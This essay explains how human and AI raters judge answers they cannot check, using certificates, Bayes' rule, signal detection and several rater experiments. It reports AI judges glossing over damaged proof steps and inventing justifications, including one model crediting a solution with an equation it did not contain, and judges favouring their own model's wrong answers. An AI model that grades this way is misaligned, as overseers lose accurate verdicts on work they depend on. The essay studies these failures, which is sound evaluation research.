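# What is lost when raters see only an AI's final answer and cannot check it themselves

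## What raters see, and when an answer can be checked

Companies that build AI models rely on raters, who may be people or other AI models, to judge whether many thousands of outputs are correct. Human raters mark some outputs, and AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' work, mark many more. Companies and researchers use the verdicts to train and test models. Often the rater sees only the final answer, such as a number, a program or a "yes", without the steps that led to it. Hiding the steps keeps persuasive arguments for wrong answers away from the rater. On hard mathematics, proofs and code, it can also remove the only thing the rater could have checked, so that correct work gets no credit.

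Each verdict becomes a number, 1 if the rater accepts the answer and 0 if the rater rejects it. In a test, the model's score is the share of its answers that the rater accepts. In training, the number is a reward. The model produces several answers to a question, the rater marks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. Because people cannot mark millions of answers, developers often collect human verdicts, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the rewards. Either way, whether an answer is true affects its score or reward only through raters' verdicts.

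### What the rater has to go on

Raters may see an AI's answer alone or with other material. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared five displays. One group of participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the raw text the model generated before answering, a summary of that text, an explanation a model wrote afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it. Earlier research on decision aids made a similar comparison. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of plates of food, some with only an AI's recommendation and some with an explanation as well.

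A bare answer is the final output without the reasoning or tests that came with it. Reasoning means the written steps that accompany an answer, whether the model wrote them before the answer (a trace) or after it (an explanation).

A rater may also get evidence other than the model's argument. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), AI judges usually receive the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes a scoring guide, a source document or a correct answer for comparison. In one of the paper's cases, a homeowner's question was how much it typically costs to build a second floor, and an AI system given three retrieved passages replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range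 per square foot.

The case for hiding an AI's reasoning from raters is that fluent explanations can mislead them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation cut the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points. Palod and colleagues found that people also accepted more answers, right or wrong, when shown a reasoning trace or a one-sided explanation. People may be attending to the wrong features. The players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) favoured explanations that quoted the question or shared its words, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. There are exceptions. On law-school admission questions, participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026)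 recovered from more of the AI's errors with its explanations than without them. Still, the pattern is common enough to make showing raters only the answer a reasonable precaution.

### Checking and solving

In the second-floor case, the judge lacked information and could not have worked out the price range from the reply, even with unlimited time to think. In mathematics, the question alone usually determines the answer, but the rater has not done the work of deriving it.

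Satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science, is a clear example. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes it using a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and the rule holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches makes every rule hold. Each additional switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches allow about a thousand, and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

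A problem might have 300 switches and 1,200 rules, each involving three switches. If a model answers with a position for every switch, the rater can check every rule with at most 3,600 look-ups. If the model answers only "satisfiable", it may be correct and may have found a setting that works, but the rater doesn't see that setting and has to find one from scratch among $2^{300}$ possibilities, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

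The list of switch positions is a certificate, meaning material that lets a rater confirm a claim by a routine check. It need not show how the model found the setting or why the setting works. A rater can safely use a certificate from a source she does not trust at all, because a bad setting breaks some rule and she will find the broken rule when she checks them all. The opposite claim, that the rules are unsatisfiable, is harder to certify. It means that all $2^{300}$ settings fail, which no single setting can establish, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every unsatisfiable list of rules.

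How wide the gap is in general between solving a problem and checking its answer is the subject of the P versus NP problem, which was still open at the end of November 2026. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the question intuitively as whether a computer can efficiently compute everything it can efficiently verify. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

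The theory of satisfiability changed in October 2026. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method that one of the company's models discovered. The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of switches. This refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that ruled out such methods. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced a refutation the same week. Nothing has changed yet for a rater with a real formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to work out that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (switches and rules, in the terms used here). No computer could store a larger input. Practical solving programs take shortcuts and handle many large formulas, but a rater cannot count on them for a hard one.

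### What remains when the reasoning is gone

Whether a bare answer leaves the rater anything to check depends on the kind of answer it is.

Some answers double as certificates. If a model reports that 97 divides 8,051, one division confirms it. With numbers of many hundreds of digits the division stays easy while the search for a factor can become hopeless. Counterexamples work the same way, and 2026 produced a famous one. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a triple of complex numbers to another triple by polynomial formulas (and likewise for pairs, quadruples and so on). If a certain quantity computed from the map's derivatives, the Jacobian determinant, is a nonzero constant, then the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that it is false, with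 this map, which he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable:

$$F(x,y,z) = \big((1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program confirms at once. $F$ sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. At $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ every term is zero except $z=-\tfrac14$. At the second point $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero.

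The map was harder to find than to check. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), pointed out that brute force was very unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant had to cancel and a polynomial of that degree has far fewer coefficients to adjust. The AI did not explain where the map came from, which *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, tries to do. The counterexample was accepted without that explanation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), dates its machine-checked verification to the day of the announcement. The three points matter here as much as the formula, because with the formula alone, a rater would still have had to work out for herself that the map sends two points to the same place.

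Raters can't check some other answers just by reading them, but can compare them with a reference answer, one already known to be correct, such as an exam key. Comparison works when there is one right answer to match. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped AI judges on single-answer questions. On news summaries, where many different texts would do, placing a correct reference summary next to the article undid 82% of what the article had added to the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that pointed at a real defect. A reference answer also exists only if somebody has already solved the problem, so references are scarcest for questions where a model's answer would tell people something new.

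Some answers are a bare number or a bare yes or no, which a rater can confirm only by solving the problem again. How hard that is depends on the problem. The determinant of a 60-by-60 table of numbers is a sum of products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and a laptop can recompute it quickly. Changing every minus to a plus gives the permanent. The best general method known for computing it takes about $2^n$ steps for an $n$-by-$n$ table, or about $10^{18}$ at $n=60$, so a rater can verify a claimed determinant of this size but not a claimed permanent, even though the two values can look exactly alike. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a size that grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

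In a proof, the reasoning is the answer. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician made public a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude's help. Without the steps, only the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is true" remains. Most mathematicians would have agreed with that sentence years earlier, but their agreement would not have shown whether a model had proved it.

A proof can become a certificate if someone writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every inference mechanically. Such a proof need not be readable. 许 reported that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two originators of the exponential time hypothesis, called the first version of the refutation that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, although OpenAI had verified the result in Lean. Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, because a valid proof of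 the wrong statement also passes. Szeider did this for OpenAI's result and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses a bound that is somewhat weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A rater who cannot fully check an answer still judges it, and simple counting shows how reliable those judgments are. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of which are correct, and a rater accepts 46 of the 100.

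| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of rated answers that are correct, here 40%. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, 28 out of 40 or 70%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, 18 out of 60 or 30%. Discrimination, written $J$, is the correct acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, here 0.40. $J$ is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about correctness.

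Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. A rater who rejected all 100 answers without reading them would be right 60 times, and her $J$ would be 0. (For scale, the 14 judges of Cai and colleagues accepted on average 77% of the correct bare answers and 58% of the wrong ones, a $J$ of about 0.19; with plain explanations both rates rose and $J$ came to about 0.17.)

$J$ also fixes how much of a model's real quality gets through to its score. Write $b$ for the base rate and $f$ for the false acceptance rate. The score, the share of answers that the rater accepts, is then

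$$\text{score} = f + bJ.$$

In the table this is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.46, which is higher than the model's actual accuracy of 40%. If the model improves until 50 of its 100 answers are correct, and the rater still accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates, the score rises to 0.50. Ten more correct answers therefore add only four accepted answers. In training, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and $J$ is the difference between them. The 12 correct answers in the "rejects" column get no credit.

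What a rater sees also limits the feedback she can give. A rater who never sees the steps of the AI's reasoning can provide outcome supervision, which is training feedback on the final result only, but not process supervision, which is training feedback on the individual steps.

### When hiding the reasoning costs nothing

If a rater can already reach a $J$ of 1 from the answer alone, seeing the reasoning cannot raise $J$ and might lower it. This happens when the rater has a reference answer, can run a complete check, or can solve the problem, though each condition has caveats.

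The reference answer has to be right, and the rater has to recognise a match when the model writes the same quantity in another form.

The check has to cover the whole claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who reviews a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and violates one, checking a single requirement at random finds the violation one time in 200, while checking all 200 always finds it. Most code testing is partial, since running a program correctly on ten inputs shows only that it works on those ten. The rater must also be able to carry out the check, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can be hard for a person.

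The last condition is unaided verification, which means checking that an answer is right using only one's own knowledge, time and tools. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who could not do this. They used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. They did so because people who could solve the problems would not have needed the explanations.

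Without these conditions, a rater has to rely on something else. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the blogger John D. Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample existed, that the problem was still open, and that it would be happy to look at a source if he had one. Cook's question claimed there was a counterexample without giving the map or any points, and Claude presumably relied on its training data, in which the conjecture was still unsolved.

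## How raters reach a verdict on an answer they cannot check

Claude gave Cook a wrong answer about the Jacobian conjecture, but a careful rater with the same information might have done no better. Claims to have settled famous conjectures have usually turned out to be mistaken, and Cook's question contained nothing that would help a rater tell whether this one was true. Raters get some verdicts wrong because they lack evidence and others because they misuse the evidence they have. Starting with an imaginary rater who never misuses evidence helps separate these causes.

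### A rater who weighs evidence perfectly

This rater knows how often the model is right and gives every clue exactly the weight it deserves, but she can't solve the problems herself. (With unlimited power to calculate, she would simply solve them.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her the odds that an answer is correct once she has seen evidence $e$:

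$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid e)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{correct})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often correct and wrong answers produce this evidence. When correct and wrong answers look alike to the rater, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence doesn't change the odds given by the base rate.

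Suppose a model attempts 100 hard problems and solves 20, and the rater earns a dollar for each right verdict. As far as she can tell, every answer has a 20% chance of being correct, so she rejects them all. She is right 80 times but rejects all 20 correct answers. If she instead accepted 20 answers at random to match the model's success rate, on average only four of those would be correct, and she would be right 68 times. On an easier set, where the model solves 94 of 100, she accepts every answer, including the six wrong ones, and earns $94.

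Her $J$ is 0 in both cases. The model scores 0% on the hard set and 100% on the easy one, and its hard-set score would stay at 0% even if it improved from 20 correct answers to 45. A different pay scheme would only change the base rate at which she switches from rejecting every answer to accepting every answer. If missing a correct answer cost her five times as much as passing a wrong one, she would accept everything at a 20% base rate, but she still couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. To do that, she needs strong evidence that differs between the two. When she is paid for accuracy and 20% of answers are correct, she accepts one only on evidence more than 4 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. When 94% are correct, she rejects one only on evidence almost 16 times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

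Real judges find it surprisingly hard to outperform a rule of rejecting every answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had three AI judges mark 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. The true answers were computed from a database of 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have given the right verdict 79.6% of the time.

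| Judge | Reference answer shown? | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.13 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.73 | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.20 | 49.2% |
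| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 0.76 | 85.0% |
| Reject everything | – | 0% | 0% | 0 | 79.6% |

Without a reference answer, the two small Qwen models were far less accurate than a rater who rejected every answer unread. Claude Opus 5.5 was about five points more accurate than that rater, but it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. The Qwen models' verdicts contain only a little information. By Bayes' rule, when Qwen3-14B accepts an answer, the chance that it is correct rises from 20% to 25%, so a rater trying to be as accurate as possible should still reject it. When Claude accepts an answer, the chance rises to 62%.

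### Why seeing more can't hurt her but can hurt a real rater

An ideal rater never does worse for seeing the reasoning along with the answer, because she can ignore it and give the verdict she would have given without it. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes part of this precise. Cutting, summarising or scrambling a document can't add information about the truth if the changes are made without using any other information about the truth. A bare answer is the full output with most of it cut, so it can't contain more information about the truth than the full output does.

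In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem comparing two reports that could inform a decision. The second report is a garbled version of the first if someone who had only the first could produce it, perhaps by adding random noise. Blackwell showed that the first report serves every decision-maker at least as well as the second, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs, exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. The final answer alone is a garbled version of any fuller report that includes it, so no base rate or pay scheme would make an ideal rater prefer the answer alone.

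Kumar and colleagues use this inequality to explain the second-floor case, and they also measured how much the missing material matters. On a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents, their three judges scored a $J$ of only 0.13 to 0.17 without the sources and 0.55 to 0.59 with them. The worst judge with the sources scored far higher than the best judge without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

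In mathematics, the question already determines the answer, so a certificate adds no information in this sense. It does save the rater computation, which the inequality doesn't measure.

Real raters can't always ignore reasoning they have read, and they may misjudge how strong it is as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 problems with 20 correct answers, if convincing reasoning accompanies 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Seeing convincing reasoning then raises the chance that an answer is correct from 20% to 27%, so an ideal rater paid for accuracy would still reject it. Another rater believes that only 10% of wrong answers come with convincing reasoning. She uses a ratio of 9, estimates the chance at 69%, and accepts. She therefore accepts 18 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, and is right 50 times, whereas rejecting everything would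 have been right 80 times. Yet her $J$ rises from 0 to 0.30, and she now accepts most of the correct answers. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the 48 wrong answers do.

Extra material can also make a rater worse at telling good from bad. In *VisionQ* (2026), AI judges compared images produced by competing computer-vision methods. Adding a reference image improved five judges by 4.9 to 9.8 percentage points but worsened the small model Gemma-4-E4B by 8.8. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a plausible but wrong document instead of the true source, false complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. An ideal rater who knew the document might be the wrong one would have discounted it.

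### Ability and leniency

A rater may reject correct answers because she can't recognise them or because she demands a lot before she accepts anything. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of some strength, that correct answers make a stronger impression on average, and that she accepts whatever passes her cut-off. In the simplest version the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime") and represents her ability. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint is $c$, positive for a strict rater and negative for a lenient one. Then

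$$\text{correct acceptance rate}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad \text{false acceptance rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Measuring ability separately from strictness helps explain how the two Qwen judges performed when they had the reference answer. They were about equally able, with a $d'$ of about 2.2 for the larger and 2.4 for the smaller, but the larger was slightly strict ($c=0.15$) and the smaller was lenient ($c=-0.25$). The larger gave more right verdicts, 88.4% against 85.0%, because most of the answers were wrong, which favored the stricter judge. If most of the answers had been correct, the smaller judge would have given more right verdicts.

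Strictness alone can wipe out most of the credit for correct work. Take a rater with a $d'$ of 1 and the same 100 problems. With a neutral cut-off she accepts about 14 of the 20 correct answers and 25 of the 80 wrong ones, and she is right 69 times. If she is paid for accuracy, her best cut-off is $c=\ln 4\approx1.39$. She then accepts about four correct answers and two wrong ones, and is right 81 times. Her ability hasn't changed, but 16 of the 20 correct answers now go uncredited. ($J$ drops from 0.38 to 0.16, since it depends on the cut-off as well as on $d'$.)

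The total number of accepted answers can hide a rater's errors. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 passages from the literature without the reference answers, it accepted 20.8% of the answers, almost exactly the 20.4% that were correct. But it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors happened to cancel out in the total.

### Solving the problem oneself

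A rater without a reference answer can try to make one by attempting the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests AI judges using 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 on business and finance, with full solutions, and the team added 40 in mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models. The AI judges then had to pick the correct response from pairs with one correct and one wrong. The paper measures their agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

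GPT-4o's κ was 0.78 on the questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on the ones it couldn't. The smaller model Phi-4 scored 0.67 and −0.08. An expert's solution largely closed the gap, raising GPT-4o's κ to 0.83 on the questions it had failed. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its κ rose to 0.86 where that answer was right and fell to 0.16 where it was wrong. Newer models can still have this difficulty. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than chance on Han and colleagues' questions about trends over time, which can involve hundreds of publications.

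A rater who accepts only answers that match her own will accept a correct answer only when she has solved the problem herself. If she can solve 5% of the problems, she will accept about 5% of the correct answers. The correct answers she rejects are to problems she cannot solve, where a model's help would be most useful to her. She also accepts wrong answers that share her mistake. Consistent with this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong responses from their own model more often than wrong responses from other models.

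Having one's own answer also affects how one reads someone else's reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took school and competition mathematics problems with worked solutions and damaged the reasoning while leaving a valid final answer in place. They shuffled the steps, cut one out, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed a premise from the question. Each of the nine AI models tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When asked to grade the damaged solutions, OpenAI's o1 detected flaws in only 25.2% of them, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. On an easier selection, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and detected flaws in 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

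The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. A model often solved the problem first, saw that its answer matched the solution's, and then glossed over the damaged step or made up a justification for it. GPT-6 Astra gave one circular solution full marks after crediting it with an equation it didn't contain. Written reasoning may not reflect what a model actually computes, so Sun and colleagues also intervened inside four open-weight models. For solutions whose flaws a model had missed, they replaced the model's internal representation of the right final answer with that of a wrong one. More than half of the verdicts flipped in every model even though the steps stayed the same, so the models' judgment of the steps depended on the final answer.

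The judges could solve all of these problems. If a judge got a harder problem wrong, the same habit would presumably count against a correct solution, because the final answers would disagree and the judge would look for a fault.

### Existing beliefs and confident prose

A rater who can't attempt the problem may ask whether the answer fits what she already believes. Up to a point, Bayes' rule requires this. If she gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, she needs evidence about a thousand times as common for true claims as for false ones to reach even odds, and a bare answer doesn't provide it. Even an ideal rater will therefore doubt surprising correct answers before other correct ones. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was accepted despite being surprising because anyone could check the three points.

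Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, makes things worse because the rater's prior belief in effect counts twice, once in the starting odds and again when the rater judges the evidence. Suppose the odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 9 and the evidence for it deserves a likelihood ratio of 9. An ideal rater arrives at even odds. A rater who gives the evidence a ratio of only 3 because the conclusion seems implausible arrives at 1 to 3 and rejects the answer.

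Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' solutions so that the final answers were wrong, then gave them to judges as references. The judges rejected many correct responses. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, their average agreement with the experts was lower with a wrong reference (κ = 0.21) than with no reference (0.46). An unrelated solution, taken from another question, did not reduce agreement (0.50). Judges occasionally recognised that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

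Raters also respond to how an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were invited to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive texts. They also reported more errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. A correct answer can therefore lose credit because it hedges. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although that may be partly because better texts sound more assertive.

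A first impression can also affect unrelated judgments. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it down as irrelevant, but they also rated it less factually accurate, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

The form of a bare answer may be enough to mislead raters, even though such an answer has little tone. Han and colleagues showed AI judges short written claims without identifying the system that had produced each one. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong claims from a system that queried the device database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched text. The two Qwen judges accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of the wrong claims from a model that had not looked anything up. Both ranked that model first of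 six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Presumably, raters are also more likely to reject a correct answer that looks untidy, such as an awkward fraction where they expected a whole number.

### Guessing and trusting the source

A rater with no other basis for a verdict can guess. Pure guessing has a $J$ of 0, but unlike the other fallbacks, it doesn't single out surprising answers for rejection. In practice raters often favor one verdict. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports tests in which AI judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 94% of answers were correct, a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 92% of the time, while accepting everything would be right 94% of the time.

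When a form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", the results don't show how often raters are guessing. Krumdick and colleagues also let their experts answer "not sure". Even with a solution in front of them, the experts did not agree on a definite verdict for 14% of the responses.

The remaining fallback is to trust whoever gave the answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an AI model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. On their own they were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. After talking with the model they reached 71%, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better by adopting its answer every time. Conversation helped them a little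 in telling the model's good answers from its bad ones, but it also raised their confidence in the bad ones when it should have lowered it. On average, it multiplied the odds they gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Some participants first read an AI model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but they were not clearly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones, as one would expect if they were looking for confirmation. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than the model alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things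 the model didn't, so they could answer the questions they knew about and defer to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

Raters seem to defer to a model more when they know less about the topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small exercise in which experts reviewed their disagreements with a model over research reports. They switched to the model's view more often when the topic was further from their own field.

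Trust in a source works like a base rate. It can help a rater choose between a strong model and a weak one, but not between one model's right and wrong answers, and in training raters usually compare answers from a single model. Relying on trust also puts correct answers at a disadvantage when they come from sources with a poor record, including a model's first successes on a kind of problem it used to fail.

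Sometimes even specialists must take an answer largely on trust. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies won't publish their methods. Outsiders had to rely on the companies' reputations and on government agencies that had received briefings. Two days earlier, a British official had called the discovery new and valid. But his agency had learned of it from its American partner, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), so his word may not have been an independent check. The companies are also replacing their own encryption years earlier than planned, which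 is further evidence for their claim.

Outsiders had more evidence they could check in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) pointed out that anyone could run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and watch it recover the secret keys. Anthropic's release also included a faster attack on a reduced form of the cipher AES, which was harder to confirm because even with a machine-checked proof, an expert would have to read the theorem's statement.

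## Experiments that show or hide the reasoning

Seeing the reasoning behind an answer never makes an ideal rater do worse, but it might make a real rater do worse. Several experiments have measured the effect by giving raters similar answers with and without reasoning. $J$ rises when the reasoning informs raters, but stays the same when it only persuades them, because they then accept more correct answers and more wrong ones in about equal measure.

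### High-school graduates and exam problems

The entrance-exam study by Palod and colleagues is the most direct test with people. The model DeepSeek R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced exam, and the researchers assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of the five displays. Each person judged eight answers, four of them correct, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

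One of the problems asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and offers four options. R1 chose $\pi^2/4-2$, about 0.47, which is correct. People in the answer-only group saw this choice and nothing else. Someone good at calculus could still have checked it quickly. The function never exceeds 0.6 and the interval is about 3.1 long, so the integral is below 1.9, and the other three options are all above 4.

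The other groups got more to read. R1's full trace combines the values at $x$ and $-x$ to eliminate the awkward $1+e^x$, then works through the remaining integral and rechecks several steps. A second model condensed this into a short summary. A third model wrote an explanation of why the answer was correct for another group, and arguments for and against the answer for the last group. The arguments against this answer were all hypothetical. For instance, one was that a sign error would lead to a different option, but the model didn't identify any such error.

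| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than chance and rejected about 40% of correct answers. With the full reasoning trace, they rejected 25% of correct answers and did not accept more wrong ones.

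These differences could easily be due to chance. Each percentage rests on about 100 verdicts. (The figures for the answer alone and for the two-sided arguments fit 96 verdicts, so those groups probably had 24 people.) If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of $J$, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.604\times0.396}{96}+\frac{0.542\times0.458}{96}}\approx 0.07$$

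for the answer-only group and about the same for the others. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of about 0.10. $J$ was 0.15 higher with the trace than without it, or one and a half standard errors, and chance produces a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Pooling the four groups that saw some reasoning doesn't help much, because their combined $J$ of 0.18 is also about one and a half standard errors above the answer-only figure. To detect a difference of 0.15 reliably, the study would have needed more than 80 people per group. The verdicts weren't fully independent either, since each person gave eight and half of all verdicts concerned the same four problems.

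The rise in acceptance of correct answers, from 60.4% to 75.0%, looks somewhat more reliable, at 2.2 standard errors. But it is the most striking of many possible comparisons in this table, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than a 2.2-standard-error difference would normally be.

Participants also said how well they knew each problem before they saw the AI's answer. The next table gives the share of their verdicts that were right.

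| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | One-sided explanation | For and against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who saw only the answer were right 80% of the time on problems they said they knew, the best result in the table. They could check those answers themselves and didn't need the reasoning. On the other problems they were right slightly less than half the time, so any ability this group showed to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the problems its members already knew. The trace seems to have helped on problems that people couldn't do themselves, where those who read it were right about 60% of the time. The paper doesn't give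 the number of verdicts behind each percentage. The top row, for problems people said they knew, probably rests on few verdicts, since the researchers had chosen people who would find the problems too hard.

### Did the traces persuade or inform?

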